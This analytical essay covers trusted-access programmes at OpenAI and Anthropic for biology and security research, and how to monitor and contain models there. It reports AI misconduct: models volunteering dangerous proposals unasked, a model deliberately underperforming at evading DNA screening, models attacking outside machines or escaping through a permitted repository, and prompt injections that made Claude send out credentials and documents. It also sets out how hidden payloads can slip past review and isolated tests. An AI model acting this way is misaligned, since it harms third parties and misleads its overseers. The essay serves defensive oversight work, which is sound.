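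Another programme, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, gives selected institutions a "less restricted version" of the company's services. OpenAI considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls before granting access. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause considerable friction for some legitimate researchers.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its mainline models and describes the customer's duties in more detail. The customer may use the programme only for "institutionally authorized" research described in its approved application. A named person must oversee access, and the customer must report misuse, unauthorised access or a breach of the terms within 24 hours. These duties mainly concern what people do with the model. A researcher who receives a dangerous proposal she didn't ask for hasn't misused anything, so she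 has no clear duty under the terms to report it, and OpenAI might never learn of it.

### What Anthropic's system cards measure

Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) gives the most detail on what a model can do in biology without safeguards. Anthropic assesses two levels of capability. At the first, a model can significantly help people with basic technical training produce a known chemical or biological weapon. At the second, it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached the first level. It judged that the model fell short of the second, but found this much harder to decide than for earlier models.

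The strongest sign of the second level came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five biologists for its *System Card* (2026) on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better. Both results are rough because there were so few teams.

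These exercises show that the model could supply a dangerous addition, but they don't show whether it would do so unasked. For the more hazardous tests, Anthropic mostly used a version of the model without its usual training against harmful requests. That isn't the version it describes for approved researchers. Participants in those tests also asked for catastrophic scenarios, so they had requested most of the dangerous content they received.

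Some weaknesses the experts found are relevant to escalation. Mythos 5 tended to accept the user's framing instead of challenging it, often carried out requests after noticing scientific flaws in them, and rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. A model like this seems less likely to invent a dangerous project during a routine analysis. But it also preferred complicated designs to simpler ones that were more likely to work, and an escalation doesn't have to be original. In the outbreak example, a known idea from the literature could be dangerous once the model had adapted it to the sample.

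Anthropic also runs an automated audit of its models' behaviour, in which one model probes another in about 2,900 sessions and a judge model scores the results. One score, "biological weapons uplift", covers meaningful help towards acquiring, producing, enhancing or deploying such weapons. It doesn't separate help that the user requested from help that the model added unprompted. A broader score for misaligned behaviour likewise combines cooperation with misuse and harmful acts on the model's own initiative. The score for reckless tool use does cover steps beyond the request, but it applies to actions and not to dangerous text in a response.

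The audit still offers some reassurance. The judge scores nearly every session on every measure, so a weapons idea the model volunteered during ordinary work should raise the uplift score. In a subset of 200 scenarios, the scores for help with biological and other weapons stayed close to the minimum. But those scenarios weren't drawn from approved researchers' pathogen work, where a judge would find it much harder to notice one unnecessary proposal among many necessary technical details.

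The September card lists a separate test of whether models attempt out-of-scope attacks in cyber work, but no equivalent for biology. Such a test would be fairly easy to design. Evaluators could show a judge the same answer twice, once after a request for the dangerous proposals and once after a request for the analysis alone, and check whether the verdict changed.

Direct evidence of unrequested escalation is scarce. In the nearest published case, a model that Anthropic had deliberately reward-trained gave weapons advice to satisfy a grader, but that model isn't in the access programmes.

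There is slightly more evidence of a model holding back. Anthropic reviewed 1,700 transcripts of automated biology tests on the version of Mythos 5 without the usual safety training. In two of them, the task included getting past the screening of DNA orders, and the model reasoned that it shouldn't try too hard to do so. Anthropic couldn't tell whether this made the answers worse. In the examples Anthropic published, the model warned that its solution wouldn't defeat modern screening.

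If a researcher has permission to test a screening system, a deliberately weak attempt by the model would be a form of sabotage, even with a good motive. She might conclude that the system is better than it is. The model's warning makes this less likely, but she still wouldn't know from it that the model held back on purpose.

### Biosafety approvals as a baseline

Biology already has written limits that could serve as a scope baseline. In the United States, an institution that takes funding from the National Institutes of Health for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material must have a biosafety committee, which reviews proposed experiments and decides what containment they need. An approved protocol typically names the organisms, procedures, rooms and people responsible.

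Policy on dual-use research addresses the risk that someone could misuse the results even if the laboratory work is safe. The US policy of May 2024 defines two categories of federally funded research that need extra review. One covers work with listed agents and toxins that could produce certain dangerous results. The other covers work that could create or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential. The lead researcher has to keep checking whether the project has moved into either category, so a model that warns her that it has helps her comply.

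That policy is no longer a stable reference. An executive order of 5 May 2025 required the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also required agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or stronger harmful properties, until the new policy was ready. An institution using federal rules as a baseline should therefore confirm which policy and agency instructions apply on the date of the work. A monitor still using the 2024 definitions could approve a proposal that the institution must now stop.

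An approved protocol is most useful when the work is narrow. Suppose the protocol for the outbreak sample allows the laboratory to measure how well the treatment works but not to alter the organism. The further changes listed in the escalating answer are then plainly outside the protocol, and a monitor can flag them without knowing whether any would work. It can also flag a proposal from the model to work on an organism that the committee never considered.

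OpenAI requires research to match the approved application, which could support a similar check. But its examples of approved uses include broad fields such as genomics and vaccine development. If an application were that broad, a monitor would also need the laboratory's protocol.

Exploratory analysis soon goes beyond any protocol. If the researcher asks why an outbreak is spreading unusually fast, she can't list the possible explanations in advance, and the right one may involve an organism or a property that her protocol doesn't mention. She may also have no protocol, because biosafety committees mainly review laboratory work and research done only on a computer often doesn't need their approval. The 2024 policy encouraged institutions to watch for dangerous computational work but didn't require them to.

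A monitor for pathogen analysis could let the model describe dangerous properties already present in a sample but send any suggestion for adding one to a human reviewer. This rule wouldn't work for vaccine developers who need to anticipate how a pathogen might change. They could request a separate approval that specifies how far such predictions may go.

A monitor can also work from the request alone. It would first mark the parts of the answer that aren't needed for the analysis the researcher requested, then check only those parts for dangerous content. A misuse classifier that is useless on the whole answer, because dangerous content appears throughout, could be informative on the unneeded parts. In the outbreak example, the unneeded parts of the thorough answer are a second explanation, a safe check and some advice, while the unneeded part of the escalating answer is the list.

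This method depends on the monitor correctly identifying what an analysis needs, and experts may disagree about that. It would also flag some warnings, because they mention dangers too. A reviewer could clear most of these warnings quickly by checking whether the passage describes how to avoid the danger or how to produce it.

### Few logs and slow checks

Sabotage is harder to establish in biology than in security work, mainly because the model's part ends before the experiment begins. In a penetration test, the log can contain every command and its result. In biology, the developer may have the conversation, but people do the laboratory work by hand and record it separately, and their records may not show that somebody used the wrong temperature or a contaminated sample. An experiment may also take weeks, by which time the developer could have deleted the conversation. Anthropic, for example,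 keeps conversations with Mythos models for 30 days by default.

Computational analysis is an exception. If the model runs code on the outbreak data, a log records the code and its output, and a reviewer can repeat the calculation. Checking the result becomes difficult when the conclusion depends on how a living organism will behave. Even Anthropic couldn't test in practice whether the biological designs from its evaluations would have worked.

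A failed experiment is also weak evidence against the model. In a trial that Hong and co-authors published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Only 5.2% of those with help from mid-2025 AI models completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The percentages are consistent with four of 77 people and five of 76.

Nearly 95% of the AI-assisted group therefore failed with no suggestion of sabotage. If a sabotaging model always made the experiment fail, one failure would multiply the odds of sabotage by only about 1.05. Approved researchers are far more skilled than novices, and current models are more capable, so their failures would be stronger evidence of sabotage. If they succeeded 70% of the time with honest help (an invented figure), one failure would multiply the odds of sabotage by about 3.3. Odds of one in 10,000 would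 become roughly one in 3,000, so an ordinary mistake would still be a much more likely explanation.

Comparing the answer with those of fresh copies of the model can help to explain a flawed patch, but it is less useful here. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 gave inconsistent estimates of the same quantities in separate sessions, so a disagreement between copies may mean nothing. Chemistry testers found that it presented figures with the same confidence whether it had looked them up or invented them. They could tell the difference only by reworking the figures themselves.

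The researcher's own expertise is the main safeguard here. In Anthropic's September tests, users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Some of the yield and dose figures were guesses. An approved virologist would probably notice a bad figure in her own field, but she may be relying on the model for statistics or chemistry she knows less well. Before starting an experiment that depends on such a figure, she should have a specialist derive it independently, because the result may not reveal the error.

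## Access programmes in practice: separating writing from running

When a biologist has a specialist check a model's figures before her experiment, a person rather than the model decides whether to act on them. A penetration tester can similarly have the model write the exploit while a person or a separate system decides whether it runs, where, and against which target. The model then can't attack a neighbouring machine itself.

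### From request to authorised use

Suppose the tester wants an exploit for one flaw in her client's web server. She names the flaw and the server in her request. The model writes the exploit in an environment with no route to the client's network and none of the client's passwords. A colleague reviews the code, perhaps with a tool that flags suspicious features. The team then runs it against an imitation of the server and records every connection and file change. Finally, a launcher that the model can't alter runs the approved exploit against the approved address.

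The launcher should also confirm that it has the version the colleague reviewed. It can do this by comparing hashes, which are short strings computed from a file and change if anyone edits the file.

| Stage | Deviation it can stop | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Steps that a precise request would have ruled out | Anything the model does despite the request |
| Artefact | Break-ins, new accounts and use of other people's passwords while the model writes | Whatever the model puts in the code |
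| Review | Visible extra functions and unexplained addresses | Encoded text and subtle flaws |
| Isolated test | A broken exploit reported as working, or files sent out immediately | A function that waits for a certain date or for the real server |
| Authorised use | An attack on an unlisted target, or a file changed after review | A hidden function in the approved exploit |

Separating writing from running would probably have prevented the break-ins by Anthropic's models, which ran commands themselves to attack outsiders over an open connection. It might not have prevented the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's agents got out through the package repository they were allowed to use. The environment where the model writes therefore needs as much protection as the one where the exploit runs.

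Separation protects much less against a hidden payload. If the exploit passes review, the tester runs it with her own authority on a network the model couldn't reach, so she carries out the deviation for the model. The same happens when she installs a patch with a silent flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that review catches 60% of hidden functions and the isolated test catches half. If the two checks fail independently, 20% get through. If the test catches only functions the reviewer would have found, 40% get through.

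The team can make review easier by asking the model only for the code that triggers the flaw and attaching a payload it already trusts. Any code from the model that opens a connection or reads files is then out of place. This won't work for every exploit, because some need a payload written for the particular target.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

Neither company's published access terms require customers to separate writing from running. OpenAI's rules for Daybreak mostly control who can direct the model. A customer with explicit permission may test systems it doesn't own, but it may not resell access, build Daybreak into a product or give outside users access. The tester's client therefore isn't allowed to prompt the model through the tester's account, so fewer people could have asked for an attack. The tester should also record whether Daybreak was on for each request.

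Customers must call GPT-6 Cyber from an internet address on an allowlist. This makes a stolen key less useful, but it limits only where requests come from. If the tester's software carries out the model's commands, the allowlist won't stop an attack on the neighbouring machine.

Under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses after processing them. GPT-6 Cyber projects with this arrangement must also use Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for dangerous patterns across related requests. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but not the conversation behind it. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop as a risk that develops during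 a task, so OpenAI is considering model-initiated harm as well as misuse.

Anthropic comes closer to limiting where an attack can go. Organisations that want Red Team Access must attest that they have outbound network controls, although Anthropic's guide doesn't specify which connections these must block. A testing firm also needs separate approval to serve clients. Under that approval, clients usually can't prompt the model or see its raw output, and receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. The review covers what clients receive, but staff may still let the model run the attack.

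Anthropic asks more of the organisations that evaluate its pre-release models. By default, their exercises must run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and the access keys must stay outside the sandbox. Before an evaluation, Anthropic wants the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. People should supervise the attempt closely, ideally with a second sandbox around the first, and the model should be told to stop and report if it gets out.

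Anthropic recommends running many trial escapes before an evaluation because the evaluation may involve thousands of runs. If a model finds a way out in one run in 500, ten trials would miss it about 98% of the time, but it would almost certainly happen in 5,000 runs. The evaluation itself then takes place under live monitoring that can end a run.

On 31 August, Anthropic promised companion practices for partners who use Mythos 5, but it doesn't appear to have published them by early December. Its guide to the Cyber Verification Program, which covers newer Mythos models, requires neither an escape test nor a live monitor run by the customer. Private contracts may require them, but under the published terms, an evaluator who attacks a simulated network has stricter containment duties than a red team that attacks a real one. Some difference makes sense because a red team can't seal off the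 network it has to test, but that doesn't justify omitting live monitoring, which would be at least as useful on a real network.

### Screening orders for DNA

In biology, writing and running are already partly separate. A model can propose a genetic sequence, but a laboratory or a commercial supplier has to make it. Many suppliers compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If they find a match, they check who the customer is and why they want the sequence.

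Suppose a model adds a hazardous sequence to a researcher's design and she orders it without noticing. The supplier's screening might catch the sequence before anyone makes it. But suppliers mainly check whether the customer is legitimate, and an approved virologist would pass. The supplier would have to ask her about that sequence or compare it with her approved protocol to find out whether she meant to order it. Screening can also miss a hazard that resembles nothing on record, and it doesn't detect a false calculation or a dangerous paragraph in a report.

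The White House science office's 2024 framework on nucleic acid synthesis screening was meant to require recipients of federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen. It did not require every company that sells DNA to screen. The executive order of 5 May 2025 called for a revised framework within 90 days, but that deadline passed without one. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary. A laboratory that relies on screening should therefore ask the supplier what it screens.

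### Why defenders want the model to run the code

An untested exploit does not prove that a flaw is dangerous. A model that can test its exploit, correct it and try again is much more useful than one that only writes a first draft. OpenAI noted in its June terms that defenders may need to validate exploitability in a controlled environment. Patches need testing too, and the obvious way to check one is to repeat the attack.

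Escape, a security company in Anthropic's programme, argues that defenders need continuous offensive testing because attackers with AI find and combine flaws faster than human teams can review them. Escape sells this kind of testing, but the workload is real. Help Net Security reported that more than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic and its Glasswing partners found in 2026 are rated critical or high severity. If each needed an exploit and a reviewer spent two hours on each exploit, the reviews would take more than 66,000 hours. The research firm Forrester similarly warns in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that when two people must approve a test, autonomous software may finish testing before they have found time to meet.

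Reviewers also tire. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but it fits the falling rejection rate among Anthropic's paid testers. When Anthropic ran the model's commands in a sandbox, permission requests fell by 84%. The tester could use a similar sandbox for routine steps and save her attention for a few decisions, especially the first use of an exploit against the real server.

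### Running the exploit on a disposable copy

A compromise is to let the model run its exploits freely, but only against a copy of the target that the team later destroys. The team copies the web server, replaces the client's data with invented records and removes every route to other systems. The model can attack this copy overnight without human approval. Afterwards, the team keeps the exploit, the report and the log, and a person decides whether to use the exploit on the real server. Anthropic already runs code for its chat product in containers that last for one session, although these protect its own infrastructure and don't imitate a target.

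The copy also gives the monitor a useful signal again. As in a sealed exercise, any attempt to reach an outside address is suspicious.

A model that writes both an exploit and the patch for it could, by mistake or on purpose, block that one attack and leave the flaw open to others. The team should first confirm that the exploit works on an unpatched copy of the software, then have a fresh copy of the model, or a different model, look for another way into the patched version. The team should also check that the patched software still works as intended.

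Every connection left open weakens the arrangement. Anthropic's office assistant, Claude Cowork, could send traffic only to approved sites, which included Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file containing an attacker's access key could make Claude upload a user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed this, as designed, because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic now lets through only requests that carry the session's own credentials. A team with a disposable copy should also control both where each permitted connection leads and what it can do.

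Isolation can hide activity from defenders too. Companies' security software couldn't see inside the virtual machine that contained Claude Cowork. Anthropic's remedy is event logs that administrators collect later, which don't replace live monitoring. A team would need its own recorder at the edge of the isolated copy, where the model can't alter it.

The larger difficulty is that a copy never matches the target exactly. It may lack the login service or the supplier's machine through which a real intruder would enter, and copying a power grid is expensive. A hidden function could also stay inactive until it detects the real server's name. A copy is therefore most useful for confirming a known flaw or checking a patch, and least useful for an open-ended search through a client's whole network.

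### What an investigator needs afterwards

If the exploit later sends files from the client's server to an unknown address, an investigator has to reconstruct every step from the original request to the exploit's use.

| Record | What it helps to settle | How it can be missing or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Request and safeguard settings | Whether the user asked for the harm | Nobody kept the conversation |
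| Scope | Whether the owner permitted it | Someone approved a change by telephone |
| Actions and their results | What the model did, and to which system | The model could edit the log |
| Reasoning | What the model had noticed about the boundary | The customer received only a summary |
| Output | Whether the harmful function came from the model | The tester saved an edited version over it |
| Who ran it, where and when | Whether the exploit went beyond its approved use | Several people shared an account |

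The last two records are especially important when writing is separated from running, because other people can handle the file in between. If the model's output and the file on the server have the same hash, the function was already there when the model delivered the exploit. If the hashes differ, the investigator has to find out who edited the file before blaming the model.

Even with a complete record of the request, an investigator can blame the wrong person. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt whose instructions included sending out cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The transcripts would show a user asking for the theft, although the employee did not know what the prompt contained. An investigator would also need the email that delivered the prompt.

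Anthropic's 30-day retention applies to its Fable models as well as Mythos. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as jailbreaks that try hundreds of small variations on one prompt, are visible only across many requests. Staff can't normally read the conversations, but a few approved reviewers can open them in cases such as an automatic flag. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

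A month of retained data may be enough to find a campaign of misuse, but the client might discover a hidden function six weeks after the test. Filters that permit exploits for a red team are unlikely to have flagged the conversation, so it would probably have been deleted by then. The retained data also doesn't show what happened when the tester ran the exploit on her client's server. She should keep her own transcripts and execution logs for longer.

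Confidentiality is a reason not to retain transcripts, because they may describe unrepaired flaws in a client's systems. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that mandatory retention could hurt its business, especially if competitors don't follow. Its answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the variant that can keep logs in the customer's own cloud. Automated systems still search the logs, but Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that flags go to the customer and that Anthropic staff needn't review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to staff the alert queue. Eligible security customers who already have zero data retention can keep that arrangement for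 Mythos 5.2 until the new system is available to them. Some vetted users can therefore work with reduced cyber safeguards while Anthropic keeps no record of their conversations.

When only the customer holds the evidence, a user who asked for an illegal attack may be able to delete it, and an honest customer can't compare her case with anyone else's. If a model put the same unexplained address into exploits for five firms, each firm would see only its own case, while a developer with all five transcripts would have strong evidence that no single user was responsible. An alert that gives only a category and a severity wouldn't reveal the match. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals and incidents among the challenges for such systems.

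The customer could preserve evidence without revealing the content to the developer by sending the developer a hash of each transcript and artefact when the work is done. If a dispute arose, an independent investigator could read the originals under a confidentiality agreement and use the hashes to check that nobody had changed them. Hashes can't bring back deleted files, so the access terms would also have to require the customer to keep the originals for an agreed period after the test.
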